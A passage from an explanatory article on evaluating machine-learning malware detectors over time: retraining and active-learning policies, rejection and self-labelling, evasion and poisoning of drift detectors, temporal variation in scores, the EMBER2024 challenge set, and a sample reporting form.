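The one-class SVM came within two points of constant retraining while retraining about a third as often. Retraining also mattered more than the choice of classifier. The weakest of four classifiers averaged 93.3% with periodic retraining, while the strongest averaged 84.2% without it.

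The comparison leaves out an important policy, a fixed schedule with the same number of retrainings. Retraining at every third batch would also have saved about two thirds of the work. If it had reached 94.9% too, the alarm would have had no advantage. An owner considering an alarm should test a fixed schedule first.

The gap between 82.5% and 96.7% probably also overstates the benefit of retraining. Berruz Chungata and colleagues chose each classifier's settings by its accuracy on the test samples from its own batch. They acknowledge this and argue that the comparison is still fair because they treated all three scenarios alike. But in the periodic scenario, they scored every classifier on the same samples they had used to tune it, while in the static scenario they did so only for the first batch.

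The task was also easier than live use would be, because each alarm was run on samples from a single known family. A working detector receives a mixture of families and benign files, so an ordinary change in benign software could set off the alarm, and a small but harmful new family might go undetected.

### How many samples to label

For many security companies, labelling costs more than computing. The four-year study of Drebin and DeepDrebin also compared several monthly update policies. In full retraining, the researchers added every app from the past month to the training data with its correct label. In active learning, they labelled only the apps the detector was least sure about. In rejection, they never updated the detector, which instead set aside doubtful apps for an analyst. The table gives the AUT for F1 over 48 months.

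| Policy | Apps labelled | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Active learning, 1% of apps | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Active learning, 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Active learning, 10% | 20,127 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Active learning, 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Full retraining | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Rejection (score for accepted apps only) | 0 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

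The first labels were by far the most valuable. Labelling 1% of the apps, about 42 a month, gave each detector nearly half the improvement of full retraining. Labelling 100% instead of 25% took another 151,000 labels and raised each score by only 0.03.

*Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. Full retraining would have needed about 138 labels a day, and active learning on 25% of the samples about 34. Full retraining brought DeepDrebin to within 0.02 of its cross-validation score of 0.84 but left Drebin 0.06 below its cross-validation score of 0.85.

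A better choice of training data can help without any new labels. Raising the share of malware in DeepDrebin's original training data from 10% to 20% increased its AUT without updates from 0.49 to 0.53. The researchers chose the 20% using only data from the training year.

Active learning selects only samples the detector is unsure about, so it misses the detector's confident mistakes. Also sending analysts a small random sample would catch some of these mistakes and give an unbiased estimate of current recall.

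### Setting uncertain files aside

The rejection policy in the table uses Transcendent, a method by Barbero and colleagues that shares its name with their dataset. For each new file, it tests whether the detector's verdict fits what the detector has seen before. For Drebin, a file counts as unusual for its predicted class if it lies close to the boundary between malicious and benign. The method compares the new file with older files of that class and calculates

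p = older files at least as unusual as the new one / all older files compared

Suppose Drebin labels an app benign, but only 3 of 100 known benign apps lie as close to the boundary as this one. Its p-value is then 0.03. If the threshold for benign apps is 0.10, the app goes into quarantine. Barbero and colleagues set separate thresholds for malicious and benign verdicts, using data from the training year.

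Three versions of the method were tested on Drebin. Without rejection, the AUT for F1 over 48 months was between 0.44 and 0.48. With rejection, it rose to between 0.76 and 0.95 for the apps that the detector kept. Setting thresholds on the classifier's own probabilities instead gave only 0.39 to 0.53. The method also worked on Windows programs, where it quarantined more files during a sudden surge of unfamiliar malware.

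Two of the three versions had an F1 of zero on the quarantined apps, so the detector would have missed all the quarantined malware. The paper concludes that it would have misclassified every quarantined app. But F1 ignores benign apps that a detector correctly passes, so some of the quarantined benign apps may have needed no attention.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Barbero and colleagues measured an AUT of 0.76 for accepted apps with one of the three versions. When the four-year comparison applied that version to Drebin and almost the same apps, the AUT was only 0.54. The two teams may have set their thresholds differently, but the published details aren't enough to tell.

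Rejection also takes a lot of analysts' time. In the test by Barbero and colleagues, Drebin quarantined an average of 26 apps a day, or about 800 a month. That is within the estimated capacity of 80 a day, but roughly nineteen times as many apps as analysts would label under 1% active learning. Once analysts have examined a quarantined app, labeling it takes no extra work, so the owner should use the label in the next retraining.

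### Detectors that label their own training data

A detector could retrain without manual labelling by learning from its own predictions. DroidEvolver does this with five linear models. For each new app, it excludes any model for which the app looks unusual, and the remaining models vote. It then treats the result as the correct label and updates the models with it.

Mistakes can reinforce themselves. If the vote wrongly labels a malicious app benign, the models learn to treat its features as signs of a benign app. They are then more likely to miss the next app from the same family and to train on that wrong label too.

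When Barbero and colleagues trained DroidEvolver on one year of apps and tested it on the next two, it performed at a mediocre but fairly stable level for 20 months. It deteriorated in the last four, in a feedback loop that they found difficult to recover from. Every month, its check for unusual apps excluded more correct predictions than it kept. They suspect that DroidEvolver's small store of older apps poorly represented the full range of apps.

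Self-labelling would have looked safe in a test shorter than 20 months. An owner who uses it should still have analysts label a random sample every month, because a detector that is going wrong can still agree with its own labels.

### Attacks on the drift detector

If a company retrains on the files its drift detector flags, attackers have a reason to target the detector too. Yang, Lie and Papernot tested such attacks in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. They assumed that analysts inspect the 500 files that look most unlike the training data and block any malware among them. An attack therefore succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware benign and the file stays out of those 500.

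They tested Transcendent and another drift detector, CADE. CADE uses a neural network to compress each file into a short list of numbers, arranged so that files of the same class lie close together. It then measures how far a new file lies from the centre of each class. A file that is far from both the malicious and benign centres counts as drifting.

The attackers knew 10% of the company's training data and practised on stand-in models. For Windows files, they could alter only 17 of the 2,381 features without breaking the program. They looked for one set of changes that would work on any malware.

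Larger changes usually help an attacker who faces only a classifier, but they helped only up to a point when CADE was used as well. Very large changes still got malware past the classifier, but they also made it unlike any known benign file, so it was more likely to be among the 500. Transcendent lacked this advantage because in this test it measured distance from the boundary between the classes, so a strange file far on the benign side could look like a very clear benign case.

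The researchers also tested poisoning, in which attackers try to corrupt the retraining itself. The attackers added a fixed pattern of changes to harmless programs and got them into the training data, correctly labelled as benign, so that the retrained classifier would associate the pattern with benign files and let through malware that contained it. Here too, more effort sometimes backfired. CADE's network has to tell the poisoned files apart to compress them accurately. As their number grew, the network moved them away from the benign centre, which made them look more suspicious.

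Both results depend on the details of CADE, so they don't show that drift detectors are secure in general. A fixed quota of 500 files can also be exploited, because someone could upload hundreds of strange but harmless programs to fill the analysts' queue and leave no room for real malware. The owner could limit how many files in the queue come from one source.

### Three years of update policies

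Retraining on new malware and hardening against altered malware solve different problems. McFadden and colleagues compared them over three years, using the same seven Android detectors and the REPLICANT attack. They tested five policies:

1. **No update:** the detector stays frozen.
2. **Active learning:** every month, the detector learns from 400 new apps with correct labels, chosen because it was unsure about them.
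3. **Adversarial training:** the detector goes through 15 rounds of hardening before release and no updates afterwards.
4. **Hardening, then active learning:** the hardened detector gets the monthly updates, but with unaltered apps only.
5. **Robust active learning:** the hardened detector gets the monthly updates, and each one also includes altered versions of that month's malware.

They scored each policy by A-AUT, which here is the average of the AUTs for detectors trained on 2021 and 2022 data. A higher A-AUT is better when it is computed on F1 and worse when it is computed on attack success.

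| Policy | F1 | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Robust active learning | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Active learning nearly doubled the F1 score but did almost nothing to stop the attacks. Adversarial training stopped far more of them but barely improved the F1 score. A company that tracked only F1 or only attack success could have thought its retraining policy was working well while the other problem was almost unchanged.

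Combining altered and unaltered samples at every update achieved both aims, with no meaningful loss of F1 compared with ordinary active learning. It also needs no extra labels from analysts, because an altered copy of known malware is still malware. It does take more computing time, since the owner has to train a new attacker for every update.

An F1 of 49 is still poor. The 400 apps a month were about 9% of the dataset's monthly total, so the owner could label more, but the four-year comparison suggests each additional label would help less.

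### Why recent samples don't stop evasion

A hypothetical example, similar to the padded spam message, shows why active learning left the attacks almost intact. Suppose a detector flags any app that scores above 5, and a malicious app scores 8. The attacker copies in two pieces of code that are common in benign apps, each of which lowers the score by 2. The app now scores 4, so the detector doesn't flag it.

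The owner then retrains the detector on the latest malware. The detector learns that another feature of the app is suspicious, which raises the app's score to 10 before the benign code is counted. But few of the new malicious samples contain that code, so the weight of each piece stays at −2. The attacker adds a third piece, which brings the total score back to 4.

If the owner also trains the detector on padded malware labelled as malicious, the benign code appears in both classes, so its weight might shrink to −0.2. The attacker would then need 25 pieces of benign code instead of three.

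The same reasoning may explain why hardening wore off under ordinary active learning, where white-box attack success rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Each monthly update contained only unaltered apps, in which the benign code was again a good sign of a benign app, so the detector could gradually relearn the shortcut that hardening had removed.

Retraining on recent samples helps once attackers have used a trick widely and analysts have labelled the resulting samples, as happened with padded spam. But this protection comes only after the attack has succeeded. Active learning may also overlook padded files, because good padding can make the detector confident that they are benign.

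The very low success rates against robust active learning apply only to attackers that McFadden and colleagues trained once, at the start, and never let adapt to the updated detectors. In their other experiment, newly trained attackers succeeded 9.9% of the time against detectors hardened in the same way, compared with 0.1% for the fixed attacker here. Real attackers can test every release, so an owner should train a fresh attacker against each updated detector before relying on a figure like 0.6%. That attacker should also be able to make some changes that the defender left out of training, since the earlier hardening failed against those.

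## Designing an evaluation that accounts for time and adaptation

A company that calls its detector "95% accurate" may mean that it works on this month's files, that it will still work in a year, that it works as long as the company keeps updating it, or that attackers can't get past it. Each of these claims needs a different test.

| Claim | Test that can support it |
|---|---|
| It works today | Score the current version on a random sample of this month's items, labelled by analysts |
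| It will still work in a year without updates | Freeze it and score it every month for at least a year, starting from several training dates |
| It keeps working under our update policy | Replay the policy on dated data, with the real labelling budget and delays |
| It resists attackers who adapt | Attack each released version, with a stated list of changes and query budget |

All four tests need samples newer than the training data and a realistic base rate. A good result on one test is weak evidence about the others. For example, in experiments by McFadden and colleagues, monthly updates nearly doubled the F1 of seven Android detectors, but almost every attack still worked.

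Even checking a detector's current performance takes a lot of work. Antivirus labels take about a year to settle, so analysts have to label recent files themselves. They can find false alarms quickly by going through the flagged files, but to find missed malware they have to search the unflagged ones. If one in 50 unflagged files is malicious, they have to inspect about 50 files to find each miss.

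### Temporal luck

A single test period can mislead because some years are easier than others. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck." A detector may score well because its training year was unusually informative or because malware changed little the following year. They trained five Android detectors on each year of the Transcendent dataset from 2014 to 2017 and tested each on the next year. The table shows the AUT for F1 for four of them. MalScan examines which functions in an app call one another, and RAMDA is a neural network that uses permissions and sensitive functions.

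| Detector | Tested on 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| RAMDA | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

MalScan was the worst of the five detectors in 2015 and 2016 and the best in 2018. A researcher who tested only on 2018 would have recommended it. Such single tests are common. Of the 42 Android datasets that Chow and colleagues reviewed, researchers had evaluated only seven on more than one split.

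Several training years also give a rough error range for a year nobody has tested yet:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of test years, s is the standard deviation calculated with n − 1, and t comes from a standard statistical table (3.18 for four years and a 95% range). For Drebin, s is 0.07 and the range is 0.47 to 0.98, which is too wide to promise a buyer much. Ten test years with the same spread would narrow it only to between 0.55 and 0.89, because results differ from year to year. The formula also assumes that the years vary independently around a steady average, which is doubtful when malware keeps changing.

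Subtracting two detectors' scores year by year is a better way to compare them, since both face the same easy and hard years. Drebin's lead over DeepDrebin in the four years was 0.02, 0.01, 0.08 and −0.02. The average lead is 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.09, so these results don't show which detector is better.

Repeating a test with different random seeds measures how much the score depends on random choices in training, such as a neural network's starting weights. McFadden and colleagues used ten seeds and reported an average F1 of 49.8 ± 0.1 for detectors with monthly updates, so the random choices hardly mattered. That narrow range doesn't show how much the score would change in another year, and two training years are too few to estimate that. An evaluator should report the spread across seeds separately from the spread across years.

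The same approach works for spam and fraud, but a bank should make each test period at least a full year because spending changes around holidays.

### Replaying an update policy

To test an update policy, the evaluator replays old data in chronological order. For each month, the version of the detector that would have been in use scores the new items. The evaluator then chooses which items to label, waits out the usual labeling delay, and updates the detector. Scoring items after the detector has learned from them would make the policy look better than it is.

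An average over the whole replay can hide a steady decline, so the evaluator should report the trend too. Herzog and colleagues use the Theil–Sen slope, which is the median slope between all pairs of months:

slope = median of (F_j − F_i)/(j − i) for all months i < j

Suppose a detector's monthly F1 is 0.60, 0.57, 0.30 and 0.54. The Theil–Sen slope is −0.025 a month, while an ordinary best-fit line has a slope of −0.045 because the low score in the third month pulls it down.

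Herzog and colleagues replayed monthly updates for ten Android detectors over 30 months, with 50 to 400 labels a month and five random seeds. Performance still trended downward for every detector, labelling budget and seed. This test used Hypercube, a dataset that Chow and colleagues built to avoid the sampling problems they had found. When Herzog and colleagues ran some of the same methods on other datasets, the decline was mild on Transcendent and absent on APIGraph and another AndroZoo dataset. A company could therefore make its updates appear to stop decay by choosing a favourable dataset.

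The replay also showed that the parts of a policy need separate scores. The detector with the highest F1 was never the one whose confidence best predicted its mistakes. For most detectors, setting aside doubtful apps even lowered F1 on the remaining apps.

### A test set made of past misses

Most malware in a typical test set is easy to detect, so evaluators also want harder files. *EMBER2024* provides both kinds, with 3,238,315 files of six types collected from September 2023 to December 2024. The first 52 weeks are for training and the last 12 for testing, with equal numbers of malicious and benign files each week. A separate "challenge set" contains 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products flagged at first. At least five unrelated products flagged each of these files in a rescan at least 30 days later.

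The creators trained LightGBM detectors as a baseline. The one trained on all file types caught 94.5% of the malware in the ordinary test set at a 1% false positive rate. For the challenge test, they combined the challenge files with the benign files from the ordinary test set. The table gives ROC-AUC and PR-AUC, the area under a plot of precision against recall. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of malicious files. Every detector except the one in the first row was trained on a single file type.

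| File type | PR-AUC, ordinary | PR-AUC, challenge | ROC-AUC, challenge | Malicious share, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.997 | 0.572 | 0.954 | 2.0% |
| Windows, 32-bit | 0.999 | 0.665 | 0.969 | 1.8% |
| Windows, 64-bit | 0.999 | 0.465 | 0.950 | 1.3% |
| .NET | 0.998 | 0.854 | 0.987 | 2.6% |
| Android | 0.988 | 0.237 | 0.910 | 1.1% |
| Linux | 0.993 | 0.601 | 0.931 | 11% |
| PDF | 0.993 | 0.784 | 0.907 | 12% |

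The drop in PR-AUC from 0.997 to 0.572 overstates the difficulty of the challenge files, because the malicious share also fell from 50% to 2%. On malware from families absent from training, the baseline still had a PR-AUC of 0.899, with a malicious share of only 0.9%. Ordinary malware is presumably no harder to detect than new families, so the lower share probably explains at most 0.10 of the 0.42 drop. ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on the share, also got worse. The chance that a random malicious file scores below a random benign one rose from 0.3% to 4.6%.

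The share of malicious files in a test set also distorts comparisons between file types. On challenge files, the PDF detector has the second-best PR-AUC but the worst ROC-AUC, because malicious files are far more common in its test set.

Choosing files that antivirus products missed biases the challenge set against those products. Suppose detectors A and B each catch 90% of malware and their mistakes are unrelated. On the files that A missed, A scores 0% and B scores 90%. A company therefore can't use the challenge set to show that its detector beats antivirus software, though it can compare two new detectors on it. Even that comparison may be unfair to a detector that works much like existing products, since it will tend to miss the same files.

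The challenge set also leaves out malware that antivirus products never caught, which may be the hardest to detect. The attackers who made the files in the set never faced the detector under test, so a good score is not evidence that the detector would resist an adaptive attacker.

A detector's score on the challenge files is also not good evidence about the future. The files come from all 64 weeks, and Raff and Kapoor (2026) found in *Trouble With Time* that only 605 of the 4,868 Windows files date from after the training period. The detector may have seen close relatives of the other files, because the creators removed near-copies of each challenge file from the training data only if they came from the same week. An evaluator who wants a fair test of both time and evasion should use those 605 files and accept a wider error range.

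Even a correct first-seen date shows only that a file existed by then. Raff and Kapoor cite earlier work in which an antivirus vendor could see a file 100 days before VirusTotal did. They also tried to estimate dates from the files themselves, but none of their models could put the files in a useful order. They couldn't rely on the compilation dates inside Windows programs either, because these were often wrong in both benign and malicious programs. Researchers without access to first-seen records therefore can't build a reliable time-aware split of Windows files.

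### How benchmarks age

A public benchmark becomes less useful each year, most obviously because its malware gets old. When EMBER2024 came out, the newest dataset of comparable size with both malicious and benign files was six years old.

Scores can also be so close to the maximum that even a much better detector could hardly raise them. The baseline detectors for two earlier datasets, EMBER2018 and SOREL, had ROC-AUCs of 0.996 and 0.998, although the datasets' creators had tried to include harder malware.

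Reusing a test set across many studies can also inflate the best reported scores. More than 600 publications have cited the first EMBER dataset. Suppose 20 teams test equally good detectors on the same 1,000 malicious files, and each detector has a true recall of 90% and makes mistakes independently of the others. The best of the 20 will score about 91.8% by luck, and that team is the most likely to publish. Detectors built on large language models add a newer risk, because the models' training data may include public analyses of the test malware.

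The EMBER2024 paper predicts that its dataset will become outdated, and the code used to build the dataset is public. Evaluators with access to VirusTotal can collect newer files under the same rules and report scores on both sets. If a new detector beats an old one on the 2024 files but not on the newer ones, its developers may have tuned it to the benchmark.

### Detectors that keep changing

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, argues that any fixed model is a "sitting duck", because an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it. Suppose a model gets 2% of inputs wrong and an attacker has 10,000 attempts. The attacker will find a mistake after about 50 attempts and can then resubmit that input, so 9,951 attempts (99.51%) succeed. To keep the attacker's success rate down to 5%, the model's ordinary error rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

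Goodfellow proposes models that keep changing after release. In his toy example, a spam filter remembers every message and refuses to deliver any it has seen before. Attackers would respond by varying each copy slightly, and the filter would also block legitimate emails sent to several people. Goodfellow uses the example only to show that a changing model can stop an attack that defeats every fixed model.

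Goodfellow's calculation can be extended to a detector that gets updates. Let r be the error rate, and suppose the attacker gets L more copies through before an update fixes the mistake, then has to search for another one. In the long run,

share of attempts that succeed = (1 + L)/(1/r + L)

| Copies before the fix (L) | r = 2% | r = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 51% | 34% |
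| 9,950 | 99.5% | 99.0% |

An ordinary test measures only r. When L is large, halving r barely helps, while a faster fix helps much more. An evaluator can measure L by getting one file past the detector, then sending copies and slight variations until the detector blocks them. In spam, where messages cost almost nothing to send, L could be in the thousands. In payment fraud, it may be close to zero if the bank blocks the card after the first disputed payment.

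Changing the model creates a new difficulty for evaluators. Developers can test a fixed model thoroughly and then release exactly what they tested. But as Goodfellow points out, nobody can yet verify in advance that a training procedure will keep producing reliable updates. A score for version 1 doesn't describe version 30, so the evaluator has to test the update process as well:

1. Save every version and record which one handled each item.
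2. Score each item with the version in use when it arrived.
3. Attack several versions, chosen at random, with a newly trained attacker each time.
4. Add some poisoned samples to the incoming data. Attacks on the drift detector need their own test, because Yang and colleagues found that they work differently from attacks on the classifier.
5. Run a frozen copy alongside, to see how much the updates helped.
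6. Before each release, run the new version on a fixed set of known files, and hold it back if it has become much worse.

The result describes the updates made so far. It supports a forecast only if the owner keeps the same process and attackers don't find a new way to influence it.

### Adapting quickly and staying robust

Frequent updates can also make a detector easier to fool. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines this problem. A detector is most accurate when it uses every pattern that helps it predict the label, including ones that attackers can easily fake. Training it to ignore the easily faked patterns makes it harder to fool but may cause it to miss more ordinary malware.

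A detector that learns while in use has an additional weakness, because attackers supply some of its training data. For example, an intruder could stay quietly in a network until the detector learns to treat the intruder's activity as normal. An update can also help most customers while harming one. In Hoffman's example, an antivirus vendor retrains its detector on data from all its clients, the detector learns a misleading shortcut, and an attacker uses that shortcut against a government network.

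The trade-off may be smaller than Hoffman feared, since adding altered malware to every monthly update barely lowered the F1 of McFadden and colleagues' detectors. But the attackers in that test never adapted to the updates, so lasting protection could still require a larger loss of F1.

Hoffman calls for measures of robustness that remain valid when a model changes. One design already offers a limited guarantee of this kind. A monotonic detector looks only for signs of malice, so adding something to a file can raise its score but never lower it:

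f(x with anything added) ≥ f(x)

An attacker can't hide malware from a monotonic detector by padding it with harmless code, and this stays true after every update that keeps the detector monotonic. According to Hoffman, Microsoft's antivirus service used three monotonic models alongside other defences. *More Is Never Less* applies the idea to Android malware. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove or rewrite code, and Hoffman notes that monotonic detectors tend to be less accurate overall.

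### A one-page report form

A short form makes it easier to see which claims a company has tested. This one describes an invented Android detector.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Training and test dates | Three runs, trained on apps from 2021, 2022 and 2023, each tested on the next 24 months; app store upload dates |
| Base rate | 10% malicious in every test month; estimated 6–12% in use |
| Label rule | Malicious if at least two antivirus engines flag the app, benign if none do; labels read 12 months after upload |
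| Decay curve, frozen detector | Average recall 88% in month 1, 81% in month 6, 70% in month 12, 52% in month 24; false positive rate 1.0–1.3% |
| Error range | Recall in month 12 was 58%, 73% and 79% in the three runs; random seeds changed it by less than 1 point |
| Update policy | Monthly, with 200 newly labelled apps; labels arrive after 14 days |
| Cost of updates | 40 analyst hours and 10 engineer hours a month |
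| Result under the policy | Average recall 80% over 24 months; 76–83% across the three runs |
| Attacker's knowledge and budget | Sees only the label; 20 submissions per app; can add harmless code but not rewrite the app |
| Attack success rate | 35% (175 of 500 detected apps); 22% with random changes; 43 submissions per success |
| Version attacked | First release only |
| Gaps | No attacks on updated versions; no poisoned training data |

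The results would not support the company advertising that the detector "catches 80% of new malware, even on phones that never update", because the 80% comes from the test with monthly updates. Without updates, average recall was 70% in month 12 and 52% in month 24, and in one run it had already fallen to 58% by month 12.

Suppose the company also says that its monthly updates "keep the detector resistant to evasion". The company attacked only the first release, so it has no evidence that later versions resist evasion. Ordinary updates can undo earlier hardening, as they did in McFadden and colleagues' tests. The first release catches 88% of malware when no one tries to evade it, and 65% of that when an attacker does, so even this version would stop only 57% of such an attacker's malware (0.88 × 0.65).
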